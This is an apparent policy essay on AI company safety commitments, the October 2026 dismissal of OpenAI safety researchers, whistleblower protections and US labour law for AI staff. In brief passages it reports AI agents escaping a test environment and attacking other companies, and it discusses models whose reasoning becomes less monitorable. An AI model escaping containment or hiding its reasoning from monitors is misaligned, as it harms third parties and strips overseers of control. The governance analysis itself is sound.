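In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. Researchers need computing power to run experiments, so this promised the team real influence over the company's resources. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI split up the rest of the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported at the time that the team had never received close to its promised share and that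 managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise did little to bind OpenAI. The company had never published a yearly amount, so it could have argued that it had years left to deliver. The team also had no contract to enforce and no outsider to check the figures.

Public scorecards may miss a failure of this kind. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on promises they had made to the American government, including one to empower their safety teams. OpenAI came first with 83%, against an average of 53%. The evidence ran to the end of 2024, seven months after OpenAI's Superalignment team ended. The researchers counted only what the companies had published, leaving out leaks and press reports to compare them more fairly. The White House had set up no way to check whether the companies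 kept their promises.

OpenAI once said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk", but Fortune (2025) reported that the company's April 2025 framework removed that rule. Under the new framework, OpenAI can release a model above that level if it judges the safeguards sufficient.

From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. In February 2026, the company replaced that policy with one based on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

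There is a serious case for the change. Kaplan told Time that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while others carried on. If the most careful company drops out, the remaining ones may be worse. But most companies in a close race lack a significant lead, so the new promise often won't apply when a pause would hurt the company most. Safety staff are also affected, because a tester who could have told the chief executive under the old policy that the company's own rules required a pause now has to persuade him that a pause is wise.

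Altman was OpenAI's chief executive both when it promised the computing power and when it split up the team. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, introduced the pause commitment and later dropped it. Changing Anthropic's policy required the board's approval, after consultation with the trust, but not the agreement of the staff who had relied on the policy.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

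An employer can also keep a policy but remove the people who act on it. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and had agreed to investigate the attack independently.

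The fullest account of how three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting. All three had warned inside the company about new designs that could make models more capable but harder to monitor. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and the researchers wanted companies to agree to keep that reasoning readable. Balesni helped write a proposal along these lines in August. He says that he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he shared a version without company secrets with Greenblatt. METR had also hired Greenblatt to help with the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was in touch with him about that.

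On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Security staff found that some of the researchers had set up automatic deletion for their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later the company dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

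The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. Korbak wrote that OpenAI verbally gave the way he had communicated with METR as the reason, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces. Wang says the company cited her access to an executive's email. According to her account, reported by Financial Express, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive at once.

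On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They asked the company to keep its models monitorable, honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators, and set clear rules for how staff may work with them. Balesni wrote separately that he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

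OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. It said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter covered, but it has not said publicly what the breach was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it agreed with the researchers that companies need to keep their models monitorable. A spokeswoman later said that the company had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She added that Wang's access to the email account was not itself a problem.

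Both sides agree that the researchers had criticised the company's direction, that some of them used Signal with Greenblatt, and that OpenAI examined their phones before firing them. They disagree about whether anyone mishandled secrets and why the company acted. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish for legal or privacy reasons, or it may have used a breach of the rules to get rid of three critics, and the public evidence does not show which. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi finds the company hard to trust because of earlier cases, such as that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says OpenAI dismissed him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

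On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to answer questions by 13 November, including what exactly the three had shared. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their letter cites a New York Times account in which two employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If that is right, the two employees had a sound warning and access to the decision-makers but still could not change the outcome.

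The dismissals exposed a gap in the company's safety structure. The Safety and Security Committee can stop a model, but nothing in the published undertakings requires OpenAI to consult it before firing the people whose findings it would need to decide when to do so. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to outsiders. He is not a neutral witness, but the firings can have that effect even without proof that they were retaliation, because staff can't tell what might get them fired if the company won't say what the three did. Whistleblower laws protect some reports of danger, but they don't cover much of an internal critic's ordinary work.

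### Data protection officers

European law protects one internal critic, the data protection officer, more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires public bodies, and companies that handle a lot of sensitive personal data, to appoint an officer who advises them and checks that they follow the law. Article 38 forbids the employer to instruct the officer on how to do that work, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and must get the necessary resources and access. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

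The data protection officer advises management but cannot block its decisions. However, the law requires the officer to deal directly with the public data protection authority, which can order the company to stop. Korbak, by contrast, had to rely on his employer's view of what he could say to METR.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Leistritz* (2022) that a country may protect data protection officers from dismissal more strictly than EU law does, provided that an employer can still remove an officer who is unqualified or fails to do the job. The German company Leistritz had dismissed its officer after a few months, saying that it was reorganising and would hire an outside firm for the work. German law requires a serious reason for dismissing such an officer, even when the dismissal is unconnected with data protection. This stricter rule matters because an employer can nearly always cite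 a reorganisation as the reason for a dismissal.

In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the data protection officer also chaired the company's works council. The court again accepted the German rule on dismissal, but added that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why or how the company processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court then ruled that the chair of a works council could not also be the data protection officer. By the same reasoning, an executive who directs the training of a model should not also check whether it is safe to release.

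### Boeing's authorised employees

Unlike the data protection officer, some Boeing employees give approvals that the company needs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises about 1,500 Boeing employees to certify that designs and aircraft meet its rules. They work for Boeing but act for the government when they sign. From 2009, Boeing itself chose and supervised them.

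After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the House transportation committee examined how the aircraft had won approval. Its 2020 report cites a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees authorised to approve work on the regulator's behalf. Of those who responded, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These employees had the legal power to refuse approval, but their managers still influenced their pay and careers.

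Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee Boeing selects for this work and provide advisers whom the employees can contact directly. The act bans supervisors at makers of large passenger aircraft from interfering with employees who do this work. Interference includes harassment, threats, and assigning other duties that conflict with the certification work. Supervisors who break the ban face civil penalties.

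The law has helped, but it hasn't solved the problem. An expert panel created by the act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who is laid off first. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations at Boeing. In one of them, according to the agency, an employee pressed a colleague to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule, even though the colleague had found that it did not meet the standards.

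### What AI companies could copy

Requiring a safety officer's signature would do most to give safety staff authority beyond an advisory role. A company could require a named officer to sign before any model moves to the next stage. Only the board could overrule a refusal, and it would have to do so in writing. The officer would need protection like that of a German data protection officer, so that the company could still dismiss someone for leaking secrets but would have to prove the leak. Boeing's experience suggests that the protection must extend to pay, promotion and redundancies, and cover the testers as well as the person who signs. The officer should not be responsible for the launch date and should have the right to speak to a named outside body.

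Aviation's written standards are harder to copy. A Boeing engineer certifies that a part meets a written standard, and the FAA can check whether she is right. An AI tester often has to judge whether a strange result matters without any agreed standard. Executives could present a refusal to sign as one person's excessive caution, and a court would find it hard to say who was right. A signature would work best for things that people can check, such as whether the monitoring was switched on and whether the testers finished their planned tests.

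In Europe and in aviation, a public authority also supports the employee. No American agency licenses AI models, so for now a company would have to create these rights by contract or in its corporate charter. OpenAI could start with the California memorandum, which requires the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs and lets the nonprofit's board settle any disagreement about the amount. The Safety and Security Committee could use that clause to get its own testers, whom the company's executives could not dismiss.

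## Employment contracts and whistleblower protection

Contracts at AI companies have mostly restricted what employees may say, though a contract could also give a safety officer the right to refuse to sign off on a decision. Whether employees are protected from being fired for criticising the company also depends on dismissal law, which differs between the two countries where most frontier AI researchers work.

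Most Americans work "at will", meaning that an employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A researcher who loses her job after criticising a release has to show that the criticism was the reason and that the law protects it. Even the reason is hard to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

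British employers need a fair reason to dismiss someone, such as misconduct or redundancy, and must follow a reasonable procedure. Employees usually need two years' service before they can claim unfair dismissal, though from January 2027 six months will be enough. Tribunals can order an employer to take someone back but rarely do, so a company determined to remove a critic can usually do so by paying compensation.

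### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI used equity that its employees had already earned to keep them quiet after they left. Much of their pay came as equity that vested, or became theirs, over several years. Departing employees received an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which also forbade them to mention that the clause existed. If they refused to sign, OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel their vested equity. It could also exclude them from the occasional sales where staff could sell their equity for cash, a serious threat because the company's shares had no public market.

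Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement clause unless it was mutual. Sayidali and colleagues credit the press coverage for these changes and note that the law gave Kokotajlo little protection.

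OpenAI's threat had probably silenced people even though the company never carried it out. But its withdrawal of the threat was fairly durable, because former employees got their release in writing and a later chief executive would find it hard to revoke.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

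1. No agreement may forbid criticism of the company over risks, and the company may not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Current and former employees get an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
3. The company supports open criticism and lets employees raise concerns publicly, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. The company does not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

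The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept because employees would judge for themselves when the other routes had failed, and publishing the details of a dangerous method could help somebody else copy it. The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process if the company had one. All four principles concern the freedom to speak, and the signatories did not ask for a vote on anything.

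### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Two years later, researchers in London found a similar restriction in their contracts. Liguori, the engineer who resigned over Google's military work, told the BBC on 21 October 2026 that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day, Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just resigned, published the clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, he said the clause made no exception for protected disclosures and that he had formally raised the problem in September without result. Dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform.

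Google responded on 30 October, when an executive told staff internally that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had removed the part that applies after employment ends from its terms for new hires. New hires still may not disparage the company while they work there, but they may criticise it after they leave. Google did not change existing contracts, so current staff still have the lifetime clause and can rely only on the executive's assurance. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that current staff want the company to remove the clause from their contracts too.

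Employees have good reason to ask for a signed contract amendment, which would settle whether a company's promise binds it. Without one, an English court may stop the company from going back on a promise that employees have relied on, but the company can often withdraw such a promise after reasonable notice.

Part of the clause was never enforceable. According to *Part IVA Protected disclosures* (2024), section 43J of Britain's *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any term in an agreement between a worker and an employer to the extent that it prevents the worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must disclose information that she reasonably believes is in the public interest and tends to show one of the failures listed in the act, such as a crime or a danger to health or safety. The opinion that Google should not sell AI to armies probably doesn't qualify, so the clause could still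 cover much of what Liguori wanted to discuss. Before speaking, a researcher has to guess which statements are protected, and the company may sue her if she guesses wrong.

Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 will void agreements that stop workers from speaking about harassment or discrimination, but it does not cover speech about dangerous technology. Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that the change takes effect in 2027 and does not apply to existing agreements.

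### What whistleblower law covers

California was early to write a whistleblower law specifically for frontier AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union applied its general whistleblower directive to breaches of the AI Act in August 2026. A bipartisan group of U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025.

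| | California's SB 53 | Britain's 1996 act | EU directive | US federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and other workers | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Listed failures, including crimes, breaches of legal duty and dangers to health or safety | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond appropriately to a serious danger, and security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI |
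| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The employer or an official body, and the press under stricter conditions | The employer or a public authority, and the press under stricter conditions | A manager, a colleague with authority to act, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation without a cap | Remedies under national law, with the employer having to disprove retaliation | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

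The California Legislature's *California § 1107* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

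SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. The concern therefore reaches the board even if the employee's manager dislikes it, which is the closest the law comes to consultation. However, a company can train and release a model between two summaries.

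### A lawful but dangerous training decision

Suppose a company switches off part of its monitoring during a training run because the monitoring would add three weeks. No law requires the monitoring, and the company's published safety policy doesn't mention it. A researcher who designs training tasks thinks an agent might now escape its test environment and attack other companies, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Her manager disagrees. She writes to a public authority, and when nothing happens, she talks to a journalist.

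If she works in San Francisco, SB 53 probably doesn't protect her, because designing training tasks doesn't make her responsible for safety risks. A colleague on the safety team who sent the same letter to the attorney general could be protected, even though the decision was lawful. He would need reasonable cause to believe that the danger was specific, substantial and large enough to count as catastrophic. SB 53 wouldn't protect either of them for talking to the journalist. The law also doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, which matters after OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

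Narrow definitions of who can report have weakened whistleblower protection before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of listed American companies who reported fraud. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites two senators' complaint that officials had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010. AI safety testing has a similar problem because separate organisations do much of it.

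A researcher in London is in a better position. The British act covers all workers and includes disclosures about danger to health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. But the danger must have happened, be happening or be "likely". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about a breach of legal duty, an appeal tribunal read "likely" to mean more probable than not. A researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 5% might seem to fail that test. She could answer that the act refers to people being "endangered", and that a 5% chance of disaster already endangers them. This argument is reasonable, though a tribunal might not accept it. If she had told her employer first, she could also be protected when she went to the press, provided she reasonably believed the information was substantially true, wasn't acting for personal gain, and was reasonable in telling a journalist.

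EU law protects her only if she reports a breach, but the "lawful" decision to switch off the monitoring may count as one. The AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that arise during development. If switching off the monitoring broke that duty, she could report it to the EU's AI Office. She could go public if the authorities failed to act in time, or at once if the danger to the public was imminent. If the company had met its duties and she had no reasonable grounds to think otherwise, the directive would not protect her. The directive also takes effect through the national laws of member states, so it may be little use to someone employed in California.

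The federal bill would cover an employee on any team, provided that she went to a regulator, Congress or a suitable manager instead of the press. Her case would depend on the company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues object that this wording makes an employee prove both a danger and an inadequate response, and lets the employer defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. They may overstate the burden, since the bill protects anyone who reasonably believes that there was a violation. But "appropriately" has no settled meaning here, and the first few researchers to rely on it would have to pay lawyers to establish one.

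The remedies may also fall short for people with large shareholdings. Suppose the researcher earns a salary of $400,000, has $3 million in unvested shares, and spends a year out of work. Double back pay on her salary would be $800,000. She might not recover the shares, because courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include it explicitly. However, no agreement could waive her right to sue or force her into arbitration first.

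The bill is not law. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that its main sponsor, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the term ends in early January 2027, though senators could reintroduce it. Three of the six original sponsors are Democrats, whose party won both chambers in November, so the bill may have a reasonable chance next year.

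Congress could also weaken California's protections. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill, would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) describe a newer draft that would override only weaker state laws. SB 53's employee rights would be much safer under that version.

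### From disclosure to decision

Even if the safety-team colleague's letter reaches California's attorney general and SB 53 protects his job, the training run continues. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of its publication and reporting rules or of the company's own safety framework, but in this example the company has broken neither. If it had, a $1 million fine would still be small compared with the value of three weeks in a race against its competitors. The attorney general could sue under other laws, most likely after the harm had happened.

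The value of a whistleblower's disclosure depends on what the recipient can do about it. The AI Office has more power than the attorney general in this case, because it can demand information and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. But officials make the decision, and the researcher has no right to know what they decided or to be heard again if the company proposes a weaker fix.

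This is roughly what advocates of such laws intend. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public reporting as ways to make companies more transparent. Transparency can lead to better decisions, but it doesn't change who makes them.

### The DeepMind ethics board

A contract can go further and promise employees a part in decisions. For instance, a company could agree to give testers two weeks with every model, or to release nothing without a named officer's consent. The remedy for breaking such a promise is less clear. Damages normally compensate an employee for her losses, and she loses almost no money if the company launches a model without consulting her. Judges are also reluctant to make an employer keep someone it no longer wants. An American company could end her right to be consulted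 by dismissing her, unless the contract limited its power to do so.

DeepMind's founders were in a stronger position when they won Google's promise of an independent ethics board, because they were selling a company that Google wanted. According to Lovely, Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had refused a similar clause. Lovely also names two of the board's members, Google co-founder Larry Page and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk. With Page as a member, the independent board was a compromise from the beginning, and it met only once.

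Neither company has published the full terms, so it is uncertain who could have gone to court. There were several candidates, each with a problem:

- DeepMind itself might have had a claim, but Google owned it after the sale and could decide whether it sued.
- The founders and other former shareholders might have had one as sellers. The founders now worked for Google and held its stock awards, while the investors had their money and little reason to spend it on a lawsuit about ethics.
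- Ord and the other outside members could complain or resign, but membership of a board doesn't by itself give anyone a right to make it meet.
- DeepMind's employees were not selling the company. English law lets an outsider enforce a contract made for his benefit, but only if the contract was meant to allow it.

Even a willing claimant would have had to show what loss the missed meetings had caused him. The founders could have solved much of this by giving an outside trust the right to sue and money for lawyers. The contract could also have set a minimum number of meetings and a fixed payment for each one missed. English courts enforce such payments unless they are out of all proportion to the interest they protect. As things stood, Google could let the board lapse without having to defend the decision to anyone.

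### A conscience clause for AI researchers

French journalists have a right that is easier to enforce, because it results in a payment. Since 1935, a journalist who resigns because of certain changes at her publication has been able to collect severance as though the employer had dismissed her. One such change is a sale of the publication, and she doesn't have to show that the new owner is bad. Another is a marked change in the publication's character or editorial line that harms her honour, reputation or moral interests. She has to prove this second kind of change, and if the court disagrees, her departure counts as an ordinary resignation. The severance is at least a month's pay for each year of service up to fifteen years, and an arbitration panel sets the amount for longer service.

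The clause makes leaving affordable for journalists but doesn't let them preserve their paper's previous editorial line. In 2023, staff at the Sunday newspaper *Le Journal du Dimanche* went on strike for forty days against the appointment of a far-right editor. He took over anyway, and most of the journalists left on terms negotiated with the owner.

AI researchers could write a similar right into their contracts. Many American executives already have something close to it. They can resign for "good reason" and collect severance if the company cuts their duties or pay, usually after giving it 30 days to fix the problem. For a researcher, good reason could be a change in who controls the company, the withdrawal of a safety commitment listed in the contract, or a release that the company's safety committee had opposed. The 30 days would give her some chance to influence the company's decision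 before she resigned.

Severance of one month's pay per year of service would be too little. A researcher with three years' service and a salary of $600,000 would get $150,000, perhaps much less than the value of the shares she would give up by leaving. The contract could instead immediately vest the shares she was due to receive over the next year. It should also cancel any non-disparagement clause, and in Britain any ban on joining a competitor, so that she could afford to leave and would be free to explain why.

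The bargaining model from the earlier discussion of scarce skills shows what this clause might achieve. In its partly automated case, a company could make $100 million by breaking its word, and it did so because a 30% chance of departures that would cost it $200 million meant an expected cost of only $60 million. Suppose that the departing group would also collect $80 million under the clause, and that the payment raises the chance of their leaving to 50%. The expected cost is then half of $280 million, or $140 million, so the company keeps its promise. Once automation cuts the damage from departures to $100 million, the expected cost falls to $90 million and the company breaks its promise. The clause remains effective for longer than a threat to resign, but it can still fail as the company comes to need its researchers less.

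The contracts would stay in force under a new chief executive. The company could most easily avoid being bound by making fewer commitments, or by wording them too loosely for anyone to prove a breach. A fixed list of breaches in each contract would help, if each breach were an event that an arbitrator can check. For example, "the company trained a model above this threshold without an outside evaluation" would work much better than "the company stopped caring about safety".

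Employees could abuse a clause that pays them for leaving after the company breaks a commitment. If 1,000 researchers qualified and a tenth of them would leave in an ordinary year anyway, 100 people could collect for departures they had already planned. At $1 million each, the company would pay them $100 million. A deadline of a month or two would reduce this waste, but it would also push critics out while they might still persuade the company to change course. Giving employees two years to decide would let them stay and argue, but would cost the company more.

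I would expect the company to prefer the short deadline.

A company's safety-minded critics are the people most likely to use the clause, and if the company had automated most of its research, it might be glad to pay them to leave.

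## Organising under United States labour law

A researcher who wants a conscience clause would probably have to negotiate it alone. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 lets employees of American private companies make demands together, with or without a union, and forbids companies from firing them for it. Employees have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the Act. The Board's general counsel decides whether to prosecute, and employees can't sue under the Act themselves.

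Technology workers have rarely used the Act to form unions. Andrias puts union membership in professional and technical services at 1.3%, compared with 6% across the private sector. The usual explanation is that well-paid staff identify with management, though she thinks they can also feel betrayed when a company abandons the mission that attracted them.

### Acting together without a union

The National Labor Relations Act protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection". This covers two employees acting together, or one trying to get colleagues to join her. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that Meta employees in at least five American offices put up flyers in May against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI models. More than 1,600 people signed a petition against the programme. An employer's surveillance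 of its staff is a working condition, so the Act very probably protects these employees.

Complaints about the safety of a model are harder to bring under the law's protection. The leading case is *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), in which employees of a Texas paper company wanted to hand out a union newsletter in non-working areas of the plant. The newsletter urged readers to oppose a state law that would weaken unions, and criticised the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage. The company said that neither subject concerned its relations with its own staff. The Supreme Court sided with the employees, because people may try to improve their position at work through legislatures as well as through their employer. It added that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to be protected.

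Researchers could therefore petition Congress together for a whistleblower law. Legal protection for a petition to slow AI down because it may kill everyone is much less secure. The blogger Scott Alexander concludes in a November 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten that the end of the world probably wouldn't count as a deterioration in working conditions, since it would damage everything else just as badly.

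Public attacks on a product are riskier still. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a North Carolina television station fire a group of technicians for disloyalty. During a labour dispute, they had handed out leaflets that called the station's programmes second-rate but didn't mention the dispute. Researchers who want the Act's protection when they call a model unsafe should explain what the danger has to do with their jobs.

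The case of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 depends heavily on how it is framed. Their proposal to keep models' reasoning readable concerned the product rather than their working conditions. They would have a better case if they could show that they had acted together over what staff may say to outside evaluators, because a rule that can get people fired is a working condition. OpenAI would answer that it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

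### Supervisors and managers

The National Labor Relations Act doesn't cover supervisors. A supervisor is anyone with authority to hire, fire, discipline, reward, assign or responsibly direct other employees, or to effectively recommend such steps, using independent judgment. A LessWrong post, *what if ai safety employees unionised*, concludes that leading a research team would probably exclude someone from coverage. A commenter replied, correctly, that a team leader isn't necessarily a supervisor, but a research lead who chooses whom to hire, or whose ratings determine her team's bonuses, may well be one.

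The Board and the courts have also excluded "managerial" employees, who make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. Employers sometimes apply the term too broadly. LRI Online's *Friday Five* describes an instructor whose employer fired him after he complained at a management meeting about bullet fragments hitting some workers. The employer said he was a manager, but a federal appeals court disagreed.

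The Supreme Court took a broader view of managers in *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980). The university had refused to bargain with a union formed by its full-time professors. The professors decided what to teach, how to grade and whom to admit, and administrators nearly always followed their advice on hiring and tenure. The Court held by five votes to four that the professors were managers, comparing them to people who decide what a business makes, on what terms it sells and to whom. The ruling did not extend to professionals whose discretion is limited to their own assigned projects, so a tester who decides how to run her tests is still covered by labour law.

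If an AI company gave its testers a binding vote on every release, they would be deciding what it sells and when. A later chief executive could argue that this made them managers, whom the National Labor Relations Act does not protect from being fired for organising. Staff can also count as managers if management nearly always accepts their recommendations, so members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may already be outside the Act, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer almost certainly is. Winning the power through a union doesn't avoid the problem, because in 1982 the National Labor Relations Board treated teachers at an Iowa medical college as managers even though they had gained their authority by collective bargaining. Staff who obtain a real say over releases therefore need protection from dismissal in a contract or in the company's charter.

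### Staff councils that management creates

An executive who sympathises with safety staff might prefer to set up an elected council for them. The *Electromation* decision (1992) makes that legally difficult. The company made electrical parts in Indiana and had about 200 employees and no union. After staff objected to changes in pay and bonuses, managers created five "action committees" of employees and managers to discuss matters such as absenteeism and the attendance bonus. Management chose the topics, set the number of members and paid members for their time.

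The Board ruled that the committees were labour organisations, because employees took part in them and they existed to deal with the employer over working conditions. An employer may not dominate a labour organisation, so Electromation had to disband them. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1994. The rule against domination dates from the 1930s, when companies set up unions they controlled to keep out independent ones, but an employer can break it even if it means well. Congress passed a bill to relax the rule in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it.

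A council that discussed only how models behave would be legally safer. That limit would be hard to keep, since testers who think a release is premature will soon complain about their deadlines. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group, has demanded "ethical AI working groups of non-managers" with a say over how Amazon uses AI and how it carries out AI-related layoffs. Layoffs are a working condition, so if Amazon created and ran these groups, they would closely resemble Electromation's committees. Employees can avoid this problem by starting the group themselves and controlling its membership, agenda and money.

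A company can also give a council the power to decide matters itself. The Board accepted this arrangement at a Texas can factory in 2001, reasoning that committees which make decisions are not "dealing with" management. But the members of a council that decides on releases may count as managers under *Yeshiva*. A company that wants to share power therefore has to give the council enough authority to satisfy the 2001 decision, but not so much that its members become managers, and would do well to consult a labour lawyer before announcing anything.

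### How a union gets certified

To obtain an election, a union needs signatures from 30% of a proposed bargaining unit, meaning a group of employees with enough in common to negotiate together. It wins with a majority of the votes cast. In a unit of 400 researchers, 120 signatures would be enough for an election, and if 250 people voted, 126 votes would win it. The Board then certifies the union as the sole representative of all 400. Safety staff would have to decide whether to seek a small unit of their own, which the company would probably contest, or join a larger one in which colleagues could outvote them.

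A company can also recognise a union voluntarily. Engadget's *The Internet Archive's workers are unionizing* reports that more than 80 of the archive's 124 eligible American employees signed up, asked its founder for recognition, and filed for an election in case he refused. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had recently declined to recognise its staff's union, and the staff won the vote by 158 to 14.

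Larger companies may resist organising more strongly. *Disorganized Labor Law* (Oswalt, 2025) calls the Act's formal route "bureaucratic, confusing, slow, and scary". It also describes workers who organised without an established union's help and won by wide margins at some very large companies, so inexperienced organisers can still win.

### What a company must bargain over

After certification, the company must negotiate in good faith, but the company need not agree to anything. This duty covers pay, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the employer refused to sign any contract unless it let employees vote on the employer's last offer before a strike and named a local union in place of the national one that the Board had certified. The Supreme Court held that the employer could propose these clauses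 but could not make agreement depend on them, because they fell outside the mandatory subjects. Such subjects are called permissive, and either side may raise them but the other may refuse to discuss them.

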